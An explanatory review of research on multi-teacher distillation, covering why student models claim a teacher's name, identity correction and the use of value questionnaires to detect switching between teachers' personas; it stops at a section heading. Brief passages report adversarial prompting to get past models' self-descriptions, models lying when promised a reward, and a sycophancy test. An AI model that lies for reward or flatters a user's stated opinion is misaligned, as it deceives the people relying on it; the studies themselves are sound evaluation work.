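A student can learn to claim its teacher's name from answers that don't contain it. The main evidence is an experiment that a researcher posted on LessWrong in 2026. The researcher took 1,000 ordinary requests from No Robots, a public dataset with human-written answers, and collected new answers from six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. A filter removed every item that mentioned a model, a company or anything else related to AI. Each student trained on one teacher's answers, or on the human-written ones as a control. It then answered 22 identity questions eight times each, and a judge model recorded which identity it claimed.

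The table shows the results for OLMo-3-32B base, a model with no assistant training.

| Claimed family | Before training | After human answers | After that family's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 25.6% | 45.5% | 70.5% (GPT-4o) |
| Claude | 4.0% | 2.8% | 52.8% (Claude Sonnet 4) |

A control is necessary because training on human-written answers also raised the share of GPT claims, by 20 points, partly because the student became more willing to name any model. Training on GPT-4o's answers raised the share by 45 points over the untrained student, but by only 25 points over the student trained on human-written answers. For Claude, the rise is about 50 points against either baseline.

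The researcher's explanation is that the student had already learned the name from web text. Recent web text contains many conversations with AI models, so a base model learns what Claude's writing looks like and that its author is called Claude. Training on similar text then makes Claude the most likely speaker. Several results fit this account. Across nine base models, the effect was larger in those with more recent training data, and Pythia, an old model, did not claim to be GPT significantly more often after training on GPT-4o's answers. Students also tended to name an older, more famous model from their teacher's family. For example, one Qwen model trained on Claude Sonnet 4's answers identified itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

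This would also explain why training on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-5.5 had little effect on which model OLMo claimed to be. OLMo's pretraining data mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek only 65,831 times, so OLMo had much less opportunity to connect DeepSeek's style with its name. The researcher suggests that newer models have moved away from the styles that dominate the web, which could explain GPT-5.5's weak effect. Claude Sonnet 5 fits this less well, because OLMo claimed to be Claude 54.0% of the time after training on its answers, slightly more than after training on Sonnet 4's. Whatever the reason, a student trained on GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3 might pick up both models' styles without claiming to be either one.

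Students that had already received assistant training varied much more. Among ten of them, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B changed their claims about who they were the most, while Nemotron models barely changed. GPT-OSS only became more likely to claim to be GPT, which is roughly accurate.

The effect resembles subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated data. In an example from *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), a teacher is instructed to love cats, and its student can pick up the preference from answers such as continued number sequences. Anthropic's original account in 2025 included a theorem that applies only when student and teacher start from the same weights. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures,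 so teachers from another company may also be able to pass on hidden traits. A student probably picks up a teacher's name from more visible evidence, since ordinary answers contain many stylistic clues to which model wrote them.

To test whether style was responsible, the researcher had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite Claude Sonnet 4's answers in a crude "caveman" style with no formatting. Two of the three assistant-trained students with the largest effects then lost nearly all of the effect. The third, DeepSeek-V3.1, kept 28 of its 66 points, perhaps because it also responded to what the answers said. But the test can't isolate style, because replacing Claude's wording with GPT-4.1-mini's also removed any subtler trace of Claude as the writer.

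### One model imitating another

A second group of researchers separated these two explanations in a follow-up, also posted on LessWrong in 2026, by having one teacher write answers in another's style. If style determines the name a student gives, a student trained on Gemini's imitation of Claude should claim to be Claude.

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each imitated the other two. Their instructions either named the model to imitate or gave three anonymous examples of its answers for each request. The students were Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Training each student on every combination of writer, imitated model and instruction type took 36 runs, each on 1,000 answers with all explicit identity references removed.

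The researchers then trained a classifier to recognise which of the three teachers wrote an ordinary answer, and it was right 82% of the time. They compared each student with a student trained on the same writer's ordinary answers and averaged the results over all 36 runs.

| Measure | Average shift towards the imitated model |
|---|---|
| Teachers' answers, by classifier | +13.7 points |
| Students' answers to neutral prompts, by classifier | +10.6 points |
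| Students' identity claims | +0.3 points |

The students picked up much of the imitated style but almost never adopted the imitated name. They still identified as the actual writer of their training answers 17.7 points more often than students trained on human answers did. The margin was about the same for students trained on answers written without imitation. The runs with the largest changes in writing also did not produce the largest changes in name.

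The average is less decisive than it looks, because the imitation was only partial. If fully replacing one teacher's text with another's would move the classifier's score by about 70 points, a shift of 10.6 points is about 15% of a full replacement. Training on a teacher's ordinary answers raised claims to its name by 17.1 points on average, so if names simply followed style, we would expect a shift of about 15% of that, or 2.6 points. The upper end of the researchers' 95% confidence interval is 2.2 points, which only just excludes a shift of that size.

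The best imitation, in which Gemini copied GPT from three examples, gives stronger evidence. Over three training runs per student, the students' writing moved 30.5 points towards GPT. By the same reasoning, the rate at which they claimed to be GPT should have risen by about 7 points, but it fell by 2.5, and the upper end of the interval was a rise of 1.4. One of the three students, Qwen, is still a poor test. It claimed to be GPT 25 points less often after training on GPT-4o's ordinary answers than after training on human ones, which the researchers can't explain, so there was little reason to expect an imitation of GPT to raise the rate.

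DeepSeek-V3.1 was again an exception. When Gemini imitated Claude, the balance between the student's claims to be Gemini and its claims to be Claude moved 28.4 points towards Claude if the instruction had named Claude, and 15.9 points if it had only given examples. But the examples changed the student's writing more than naming Claude did. The shift in which model DeepSeek claimed to be therefore came from something the classifier didn't measure well, such as how Claude approaches a request.

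Results from the other students suggest that some trace of the actual writer survives imitation and passes on the writer's name, though the researchers haven't identified such a trace. Human-written answers make a poor neutral baseline because training on them strongly suppressed the students' original names. Part of the 17.7 points could come from that suppression, so the researchers based their main comparison on the writer's own ordinary answers.

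Both studies are forum posts, and most of their results come from one training run per condition. With only 22 questions, small differences could also be chance. More importantly for multi-teacher distillation, each student trained on text from a single writer, so neither study tested whether a student trained on a mix of GPT-4o's and Claude's answers would choose one name, alternate between them or combine them.

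### Separating the name from style and values

The imitation study separates a model's name from its style. The first researcher also looked at whether a model's values change along with the name it gives, using Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Before any further training, the model claimed to be Claude in 0.6% of its answers. This rose to 4.0% after training on human-written answers and to 40.3% after training on Claude's. The researcher then asked the model 20 questions on politically sensitive Chinese topics, five times each, and gave the same questions to the Claude and GPT-4o teachers.

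The teachers almost never asserted the Chinese government's position, while all the Qwen versions did so significantly more often. The version that often claimed to be Claude still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 described Taiwan's status as "complex and contested". The researcher calls this test preliminary. It covers only one subject, Qwen's developers may well have trained Qwen deliberately on that subject, and the 1,000 everyday answers contained little that would change its position. Still, the test shows that a student can take on another model's name without adopting that model's opinions.

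The LessWrong post on seven models assigned a name and measured what else changed. It focused mainly on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and GLM 5.2. With an empty system prompt on 17 July 2026, Kimi said it was Claude in four of ten answers. The table compares both models' habits with Claude's, with and without the instruction "You are Claude".

| Share of answers with | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM | GLM as Claude | Kimi | Kimi as Claude |
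|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A phrase such as "I want to be direct with you" | 88% | 12% | 42% | 11% | 11% |
| "I appreciate" | 1% | 11% | 61% | 21% | 23% |
| An em dash | 0% | 54% | 93% | 95% | 92% |

Kimi's style hardly changed with the name, although Kimi was the model that had used it unprompted. GLM's style shifted towards something like a caricature of Claude, with far more thanks and em dashes than the real Claude used on the same questions. The researchers chose these markers by hand, so the comparison is exploratory.

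GLM's behaviour changed along with its style. When it was told it was Claude, its share of uncensored answers on sensitive Chinese topics rose from 17% to 85%. But a prompt that placed its developer in the West, without mentioning Claude, produced 62–81%. When the user promised a reward for lying, the Claude identity lowered GLM's rate of lying from as much as 69% to 22%, but other assistant identities gave rates of 20–40%, and a prompt containing only the date gave 43%. Most of the apparent effect of Claude's name therefore had other causes. A tester who assigns names to a student should include a teacher's name, an unrelated model's name and a prompt with no name.

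These results suggest that the names a student gives are weak evidence of whether it has one stable persona. A student that always gives the same name may still answer programming questions like teacher A and requests for advice like teacher B. Wrong or varying names also don't necessarily mean that a student is switching between teachers. OLMo claimed to be Claude in about half its answers after training on Claude alone, when it had no second teacher to switch to. Because students with one teacher also give inconsistent names, a tester needs to know how inconsistent they are before interpreting the names given by a student with two.

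### The dispute over causes

Before these experiments, researchers had explained wrong names in two conflicting ways. Li and colleagues attributed them to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible falsehoods. Using 77 questions, they found identity confusion in 7 of 27 models. They then compared how often different parts of speech appeared in the confused models' answers and in the answers of the models they claimed to be. The frequencies were similar across versions of the same model, but clearly different between the confused models and the ones they named. Li and colleagues concluded that the confused models were not copies and must have been hallucinating.

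In 2025, Lee and colleagues treated such contradictions as signs of distillation. They automatically searched for adversarial prompts that would get past models' learned self-descriptions, then counted answers that contradicted known facts about the model. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave suspicious answers most often, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao gave almost none. About a third of Qwen-Max's clearly false claims referred to Claude. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that some of their prompts encouraged role-play and that hallucination could also produce contradictions.

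The argument from hallucination has a gap, because a wrong name can be a systematic effect of training on another model's outputs even if it looks like any other hallucination. In the 2026 experiment with 1,000 answers, the researcher changed only who had written the answers, and claims to be Claude rose from 2.8% to 52.8%. Comparing writing can rule out a renamed copy, but it can't rule out this effect, since a student may learn a name from a small amount of another model's text and keep its own way of writing.

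The same experiment suggests that a wrong name does not prove distillation. OLMo claimed to be GPT in a quarter of its answers before the researcher trained it on anything, and in nearly half after training on answers written by people. A model can learn to call itself GPT from AI-generated text on the web, even if no developer collected a competitor's outputs. The absence of a teacher's name does not rule out distillation either. Three of the six teachers left little trace in OLMo's claims, so a developer could distil from one of them and still pass the test.

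Some names are stronger evidence of a student's training than others. OLMo was about 1.5 times as likely (70.5/45.5) to claim to be GPT after training on GPT-4o's answers as after training on human ones. It was about 19 times as likely (52.8/2.8) to claim to be Claude after training on Claude's answers as after training on human ones. If a tester considered the two histories in each comparison equally probable beforehand, one GPT claim would raise the probability of training on GPT-4o to only about 61%, while one Claude claim would raise the probability of training on Claude to about 95%. These ratios apply only to OLMo and these training comparisons, and further answers from the same student add less evidence because they aren't independent. A tester should estimate new ratios from control students built on the same base model as the student being tested.

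Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to decide a real case. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* alleges that Moonshot collected over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, far more than the 1,000 answers that changed the name OLMo gives itself. The post on Kimi and GLM describes a study by Ryan Greenblatt in which K3, given the start of a reply to continue, reproduced dated version labels for Claude models. These labels are more specific than a name, but they also appear in public code that uses Claude. Greenblatt found that most of K3's claims to be Claude came from one wording of the question. All of this is consistent with distillation, but it doesn't show whether K3 behaves like Claude in some contexts and like another model in others. The stylistic evidence in the table above gives no sign that it does.

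### How later training hides a name

Developers can easily correct a model's name by adding training examples in which it answers identity questions correctly and by replacing other models' names in the data. Neither step has to change how the model writes or what it prioritises. A commenter on the post about Kimi thought replacing the names was so easy that careless copying did not seem enough to explain K3's claims.

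Lee and colleagues' results show how much identity claims can change after pretraining. The base version of Qwen 2.5 7B falsely claimed another identity in about 21% of attempts, and the assistant version did so in 0.1%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rates were 29% and 8%. Lee and colleagues took this to mean that base models show more distillation. But the assistant version starts from the base model's weights, so it began its later training with whatever the base model had learned from other models' text. A simpler reading is that the later training taught the assistant what to call itself. Phi-4 supports this reading, because most of its answers under adversarial questioning named Microsoft, even though Microsoft had openly used GPT's outputs to train it.

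The same change can happen between releases. Krishna and Jain's strict rate fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. They suggest stronger identity training as one possible reason but say this needs further investigation. The change can also happen within days. K3 claimed to be Claude on 17 July, but the researchers found no such claims in 40 new answers on 20 July. They suspect that Moonshot had changed how it served the model. Such a change might not involve any training.

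Identity training may also make a model less likely to adopt a new name. In the 2026 experiment, the base versions of Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma-4 31B adopted their teachers' names much more readily than the assistant versions did. A developer who distils several teachers into an assistant could therefore see no change in its name and wrongly conclude that its character had stayed the same.

If a model gives the same answer to every identity question, its developer may have corrected an earlier answer. In Li and colleagues' test, iFlytek's Spark, which had earlier seemed to name OpenAI as its developer, answered every identity question with the same self-introduction. In such cases, a tester can try indirect questions and other languages. If the developer provides checkpoints, the tester can also ask the same questions before and after the identity training. If the name changes but the model still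 resembles its teachers as much as before, the training has changed only what the model calls itself.

Questions with no connection to identity may be more informative than any of these, because developers have little reason to train a model to change its answers to them. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies a model by requesting single words, such as a colour or a fruit, and comparing the answers with those of known models. With forty answers, it picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases, compared with about 1% for guessing. A tester could put such questions to a distilled student in a mathematics conversation and in one about personal advice, then check whether its answers shift from one teacher's favourites to another's. Nobody has yet shown that students inherit their teachers' favourites, so a tester would first need to check this in students with a single teacher.

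### Names that vary with the language

Researchers have most often seen the name a model gives itself change with the language of the conversation. Without a system prompt, 36 or 38 of the 102 models in the survey (the post gives both figures) claimed to be another model at least once. Several did so only in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered one Chinese question as ChatGPT and another as DeepSeek.

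ZenMux's *Data Explorer* reports how often each model names itself correctly in ten languages. The rate ranged from 0.9% in French to 98.2% in Chinese for Tencent's hy3-preview, from 26% in Korean to 95% in Chinese for GLM-5.1, and from 66% in English to 100% in Korean for GPT-5.5. ZenMux sells access to models, so these are a vendor's figures. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model gave a wrong name, because it may have only called itself an AI assistant.

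Context-triggered switching is one possible explanation for such a pattern. If teacher A supervised the Chinese prompts and teacher B the English ones, the student might well answer as A in Chinese. There are also two simpler explanations. Developers may have written most of their identity examples in one or two languages, so that the correction never reached the others. Or, since some assistants appear more often in one language's web text than in another's, a model without a firm answer may name whichever one is most familiar in the language of the prompt.

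A tester can check both explanations with the controls used for other cues. If the student already called itself DeepSeek in Chinese before distillation, the new teachers didn't cause it. If a control student with randomly assigned teachers shows the same difference between languages, the difference doesn't come from how the developer divided the teachers.

### Which patterns would indicate switching

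Asking the student who it is can help reveal switching between teachers only if the teachers have different names. When all the teachers are specialised versions of one model, as Hugging Face says is usual, they share a name, so the student's claims about its identity can't show which teacher it is following. The test is most useful when a developer has pooled answers from different companies' models.

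The prompt also has to include the suspected cue. A student that switches between its teachers' personas by topic may answer a bare "Who are you?" with its default name, because the question contains neither mathematics nor a personal problem. The tester can, for example, ask the question in a comment in a Python file in one set of conversations and after two sentences about a bereavement in another.

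The question should come in the first message. If the student has just written a solution in A's style, that text may suggest A's name, much as Claude-like training text suggested Claude's name to OLMo.

The table shows how a tester might combine names with a habit unrelated to identity. As before, teacher A supervised programming and uses the name Alex in examples, while teacher B supervised advice and uses Sam. The percentages are invented.

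| A's name (programming / advice) | A's example name (programming / advice) | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 10% | 90% / 10% | Context-triggered switching |
| 70% / 10% | 50% / 50% | The name depends on the topic, with no sign that other habits do |
| 0% / 0% | 90% / 10% | Switching, with identity training covering the name |
| 0% / 0% | 50% / 50% | No sign of switching by topic |

The name adds information only in the first two rows. A tester who relied on the name alone would miss the switch in the third row and report a false one in the second. Evidence for switching is therefore strongest when A's name and A's unrelated habits appear under one cue, B's appear under another, and neither the student before distillation nor the student with randomly assigned teachers shows the same pattern.

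To test for random switching, the tester can again put two questions in one message, this time asking for a short example involving two people and then for the model's name. Suppose the student gives A's name in half its answers and uses Alex in half. If the two choices are unrelated, both should match the same teacher in about half the answers. A rate nearer 80% would suggest that they come from the same teacher. Web text is unlikely to have taught the student which assistant prefers Alex, so the associations that gave OLMo its name would not easily explain the match.

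## Value questionnaires and what they show

The name a model gives itself is a poor guide to its values. In the small test on Chinese politics, Qwen kept its own opinions even after training had led it to call itself Claude. To learn whether a student's priorities change with the context, a tester has to measure them separately from the name. Researchers usually start with questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people.

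### Ten values and forty portraits

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values that people everywhere hold to different degrees.

| Value | Goal |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards |
| Power | Status and control over people or resources |
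| Security | Safety and stability |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social norms |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |

The 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40) measures these values without asking about them directly. Each item describes a person, such as someone who wants to live in secure surroundings and avoids danger. The respondent rates on a six-point scale how similar they are to that person. Three to six items cover each value.

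Schwartz's theory concerns priorities, so only the relative scores matter. To score the questionnaire, a tester averages the ratings for each value and subtracts the respondent's average over all 40 items. Suppose one model's ratings average 5.5 for benevolence and 5.3 overall, while another's average 5 for benevolence and 3.5 overall. Their benevolence scores are 0.2 and 1.5, so benevolence has more weight in the second model's answers, despite its lower raw rating. The ten scores form the value profile.

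### Comparing profiles after different conversations

In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) used the PVQ-40 to test whether an unrelated conversation changes a model's values. They had two copies of the same model talk to each other, one playing a human user. The user's opening message set the topic by asking for a joke, a shared poem, a grammar check or a fact about the Battle of Hastings, or by making a chess move. After three messages, the researchers inserted a questionnaire item as the user's next message. They asked each item in a separate copy of the conversation, so no answer could influence another. They took the most probable of the six answer letters as the model's answer, and repeated the process with 50 orders of the answer options.

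They then calculated two kinds of stability. Ipsative stability is how consistently one respondent ranks its values across contexts. It is high if, for example, a model puts benevolence above tradition after every conversation. Rank-order stability is how consistently several respondents keep the same order on one value. It is high if one model always cares more about tradition than another does. Ipsative stability is the right measure for a single student, because rank-order stability needs a group. Rank-order stability becomes useful when a tester has several students to compare, such as ones trained with different mixtures of teachers.

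When no two values tie, the correlation between two rankings of the ten values is

*r* = 1 − Σ*d*² / 165,

where *d* is the difference between a value's ranks in the two contexts. Kovač and colleagues calculated the correlation for each pair of topics and averaged the results.

The 21 models tested are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Without an assigned character, ipsative stability was 0.84 for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, 0.73 for Qwen-72B, 0.47 for LLaMa-2-70b-chat and 0.17 for the last model's base version, which had no chat training. Every model with instruction or chat training was more stable than its base version. Studies of people found 0.66 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.59 between 20 and 28. The researchers point out that this comparison favours the models, because the people had years in which to change, whereas only the topic of conversation changed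 for the models. A model that scores above the human figures therefore isn't necessarily as stable as a person, though one that scores below them is clearly unstable.

Another of their experiments shows how a model can have high ipsative stability and still lose the character it is playing. When Mixtral played 60 characters from Tolkien's books, rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to about 0.16 after 43, while ipsative stability barely changed. Kovač and colleagues compared each character's profile with the one Mixtral gave without any character or conversation, and found that the characters' profiles had all moved towards it. Each profile still changed little with the topic, but it no longer reflected the character. For a distilled student, the equivalent test is to compare its profile with each teacher's.

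A more recent study covers newer models but measures context effects differently. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 106 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and converted the answers into scores for Schwartz's values. The questions were placed in 625 scenarios that varied economic pressure, social norms, hierarchy and risk to the community. Scores for power, stimulation and hedonism changed most with the scenario, while scores for universalism and benevolence hardly changed.

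Unlike a chat about grammar, these scenarios give a model some reason to answer differently, so the shifts may be reasonable adaptation. They are probably also the weakest evidence that having several teachers made a student's values unstable. If a student's hedonism score changes when the user is under financial pressure, the scores of many models that were not distilled from several teachers might change too.

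### How an average can hide two teachers

An invented example shows why a single stability figure is not enough. Suppose teacher A ranks ten values, from most to least important, as self-direction, achievement, universalism, benevolence, security, stimulation, conformity, hedonism, tradition and power. Teacher B ranks them as benevolence, universalism, security, self-direction, conformity, hedonism, achievement, tradition, stimulation and power. The squared differences between their ranks add up to 66, so the rank correlation between the teachers is 0.60.

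The student has teacher A's values after a conversation about mathematics or programming, and teacher B's after one about a job offer or a bereavement. Its answers are slightly noisy, so in each context two adjacent values swap ranks. These are universalism and benevolence after mathematics and after bereavement, security and stimulation after programming, and hedonism and achievement after the job offer. The table gives the correlations.

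| Context | Mathematics | Programming | Job offer | Bereavement | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Programming | 0.98 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Job offer | 0.68 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Bereavement | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.99 |

The six correlations between different contexts average 0.73, the same as Qwen-72B's stability and higher than either human figure. A tester who reported only this average would call the student fairly stable, although it switches completely between two teachers. A student with one set of values and noisier answers could also average 0.73, but its six correlations would all be fairly close to that figure.

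The last two columns are needed because the contexts could also fall into two groups through adaptation or a return to earlier habits. Neither would bring the profile after bereavement closer to B's. If the student blended A and B by averaging their rankings, its own ranking would correlate at about 0.87 with A's and 0.91 with B's in every context.

The tester should also give the questionnaire twice in the same context. If the two resulting profiles correlate at only 0.75, a correlation of 0.73 between profiles from different contexts is not evidence that context affects the answers.

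### Teachers with similar values

The example works because the teachers' profiles differ. If they correlated at 0.95, a student could switch completely from one to the other and its own profiles would still correlate at about 0.95, a drop that could easily be mistaken for ordinary noise. A tester should give the questionnaire to the teachers first, and use it on the student only if the teachers' profiles differ from each other clearly more than each teacher's profile varies between repeated runs.

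Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that many pairs of teachers would fail this check. The newer models in their study clustered more tightly than people do, mostly at the edge of the range of human profiles. The table shows the three most prominent values for five of these models.

| Model | Most prominent values |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Stimulation, hedonism, universalism |
| Kimi K2 | Stimulation, self-direction, hedonism |
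| DeepSeek Chat | Stimulation, self-direction, achievement |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Achievement, stimulation, conformity |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Universalism, hedonism, benevolence |

Kimi K2 and DeepSeek Chat look like a poor pair of teachers for this test because their value profiles are similar, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro share none of their top three values. But the two Claude models' answers varied much more than those of the other commercial models in the comparison (dispersion of 0.45 and 0.48, against 0.07 to 0.22), so a tester would need more samples to measure a Claude teacher's profile. Teachers trained from the same base model may have even more similar profiles than any of these pairs.

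Reasoning before answering also affects a model's value profile. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it slightly raised scores for hedonism and achievement. It also made models 10–14% less sensitive to economic, social and hierarchical pressure but 13% more sensitive to risk. If a student writes out its reasoning only after a conversation about mathematics, a tester could mistake the effect of reasoning for an effect of the topic. The tester should require reasoning in every context or in none.

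### Why separate questions hide random switching

Asking each item in a separate copy of the conversation keeps the answers independent, but it can hide random switching. As with the warmth scores, a student that switches evenly between its teachers' values has the same average ratings as one that blends them. Those averages are also the same after every conversation, so the profile looks stable.

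Using the most probable answer, as Kovač and colleagues did, hides the switching in a different way. Like sampling at temperature zero, it makes one teacher appear dominant even if the student follows it only slightly more often than the others. A low temperature has almost the same effect. At temperature 0.1, probabilities of 55% and 45% for two ratings become about 88% and 12%.

The tester therefore has to ask several items in one message at temperature 1, for the same reason that pairs of yes-or-no questions must share a conversation. Suppose teachers A and B lean towards opposite ends of the scale on 12 items, and each answers on its own side 80% of the time. A student that follows one teacher for the whole message would give at least nine answers on one teacher's side in about 79% of conversations. A student that picks a side independently for each item, with equal probability, would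 do so in about 15%. As with the yes-or-no questions, A should lean high on half the items and low on the others.

### Answer order, refusals and socially desirable answers

Models often favour an option because of its position in the list, which can make their values look more stable than they are. If a tester shuffles the options differently for each item but reuses those orders in every context, a model that always picks the first option will produce the same arbitrary profile each time, with an ipsative stability of 1.

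Using new orders in each context prevents this. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave every item twice, once with the scale running from high to low and once from low to high, then averaged the ratings. A model that always picked the first option would get the same score, in the middle of the scale, on every item, which a tester would notice.

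Refusals are harder to handle because researchers tend to remove them. Song and colleagues left one model out of an analysis, and another out of their tests with assigned personas, because each often gave no answer. Costa and Vicente repeated a question until the model gave a valid rating. Kovač and colleagues considered only the six answer letters, so their method would record an answer even when the model would otherwise have refused.

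When a student model has several teachers, a refusal can be a sign of which one it is following. Suppose teacher A refuses 80% of questions about its values, often saying that it is an AI and has none, while teacher B refuses 10%. If the student follows each teacher half the time and the tester discards the refusals, only about 18% of the remaining answers come from A, so B would seem strongly dominant even though the student follows both equally. The tester should report the refusal rate for every context and teacher alongside the scores.

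Socially desirable answers can make different teachers look the same. Song and colleagues asked models whether an item measured a given value or trait. On an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, the models averaged between 0.69 and 0.83 on four established questionnaires, but only 0.09 on realistic requests paired with possible answers. A model that recognises what an item is about can give the answer its training favours. In their questionnaire answers, the models rated benevolence and universalism above power. In Zhang and colleagues' study, which used a different questionnaire, stimulation more often ranked highest, so testers should compare teachers and students only on the same items.

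Song and colleagues also rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious. On the PVQ-40, the value an item was meant to measure explained 53% of the variation in models' ratings before rewriting and 43% afterwards. That drop could be due to chance, but the drop on a personality questionnaire was much clearer, from 49% to 24%. They also compared four models before and after instruction training. Training raised the share for the original PVQ-40 items from 42% to 61%, but left it at about 45% for the rewritten ones. Models may therefore appear to have a stable set of values partly because they recognise what a question is meant to measure.

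### Whether the answers predict behaviour

A questionnaire could still be useful if models acted on the priorities they reported. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Personality Illusion* by comparing how 12 instruction-trained models answered questionnaires with how they behaved in tasks adapted from psychology. The questionnaires covered self-regulation and the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

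In the risk-taking test, a model was told that some of 32 cards would deduct points, then chose how many to turn over. In the social bias test, it matched names from two social groups with good and bad words. The honesty test compared the model's confidence in its factual answers with their accuracy, and with its confidence when it reviewed them. In the sycophancy test, the model judged a moral dilemma, then judged it again after a user stated the opposite opinion.

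Han and colleagues used earlier research on people to set an expected direction for most links between a trait and a task. Only about 24% of the links in models were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the expected direction, when chance would give 50%. Larger models did somewhat better. Across all links, significant or not, the share in the expected direction was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, but only Qwen3-235B's share was clearly above chance.

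Prompts changed the models' self-reports but did not reliably change their behavior. Han and colleagues tried to predict from a model's scores whether its prompt had told it to be agreeable. Self-reported agreeableness was a strong predictor, with regression coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4, while sycophancy, the behavioral measure, had coefficients between −0.05 and 0.32.

The results for individual models are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, so they could only check whether small differences in its self-reports between prompts, temperatures and repetitions matched differences in its behaviour. If a model's self-reports hardly varied, there was little to compare with its behaviour. Two teachers with very different self-reports might still behave differently. Matching the links between self-reports and behaviour found in people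 is also a demanding standard, because a model could have stable links that go the other way.

Kovač and colleagues found a weak connection between PVQ-40 scores and simulated donations. They had models play Tolkien's characters and decide how many of their coins to give a beggar. In the more stable models, characters that scored higher on benevolence and universalism gave more, and those that scored higher on power and achievement gave less. But even the strongest correlation was below 0.3.

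### Realistic requests and forced choices

One objection to such results is that the questionnaires are at fault, and that a model's responses to requests for help would be a better test. Song and colleagues tested this with eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, using Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real requests with five possible answers each. Earlier researchers had asked 681 people how closely each answer matched their own thinking, and had used the same people's questionnaires to link answers to values. For each model, Song and colleagues calculated the log-probability of each answer, then averaged the results for the answers linked to each value.

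The resulting profiles matched the questionnaire profiles poorly. The PVQ-40 and a shorter 21-item version correlated at 0.74 on average, but the PVQ-40 and the profile from realistic requests correlated at only 0.31. This second correlation ranged from −0.08 for Qwen3-30B to 0.72 for Qwen2.5-72B. The two methods do overlap for people, because participants' questionnaires helped predict which answers they considered close to their own thinking.

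Tests with assigned personas gave a similar result. Song and colleagues told models to answer as, for example, a young or right-wing person, and compared the change in values with survey data on such people. The similarity, where 1 means the same pattern of changes, averaged 0.60 for the PVQ-40 questionnaire but −0.03 for realistic requests.

Even so, the study doesn't establish that models have no consistent values in ordinary use. Value labels explained only 8.4% of the variation in people's own ratings of the answers, against 2.3% expected by chance, so the realistic test is noisy too. It also measures the probability of fixed answers, which can depend on their wording. *GYROval* (2026), a study that compares value tests, reports that GPT-4o wrote the answers in Value Portrait. A model distilled from GPT-4o might therefore assign all of them a higher probability because of their style.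 This effect should largely cancel out when values are compared with each other, but a tester should check that using answers written by a model unrelated to the teachers.

Song and colleagues' comparison of models before and after instruction training is the most relevant result for distillation. Training changed both the models' questionnaire profiles and the profiles measured from their answers to users, but the two sets of changes were almost unrelated. Students usually learn from ordinary answers, so distillation could change what a student recommends to users without changing its questionnaire scores to match. A student could therefore have a stable PVQ-40 profile and still give teacher A's advice in some conversations and teacher B's in others.

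On a rating scale, a model can approve of both honesty and kindness, but a dilemma forces it to choose between them. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) uses the PVQ-40 alongside dilemmas that put Schwartz's values in direct conflict. *STONIC* (2026) makes the related point that a model can recognise a value without preferring it.

Some evidence suggests that models' choices are more stable than their self-reports. *GYROval* reports a test of how consistent each was across five contexts, using a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreement was 0.762 for values inferred from choices and 0.550 for stated values. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.692 and 0.629. Greater stability would make a switch easier to detect against the noise, but it doesn't prove that the choices predict what a model will do for users.

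Choices have also already distinguished students with different teachers, in Tang and Yen's test that set an operational goal against human safety.

To get a full value profile from choices, a tester can write dilemmas for each of the 45 pairs of Schwartz values. In one about benevolence and conformity, a manager might know that a friend on the team will lose their job and have orders to keep quiet. The tester then fits a score *s* for each value, such that the probability of choosing value *i* over value *j* is

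*P*(*i* over *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*s*ⱼ − *s*ᵢ)).

When two values' scores differ by 1, the model chooses the higher-scoring value about 73% of the time. The tester fits the scores separately for each context and teacher, then builds the same correlation table as before. Each dilemma should appear with its options in both orders and should not name the values. Some should appear as ordinary requests for advice, with no listed options, since a model may treat an obvious dilemma as another questionnaire.

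### Questionnaires under assigned roles

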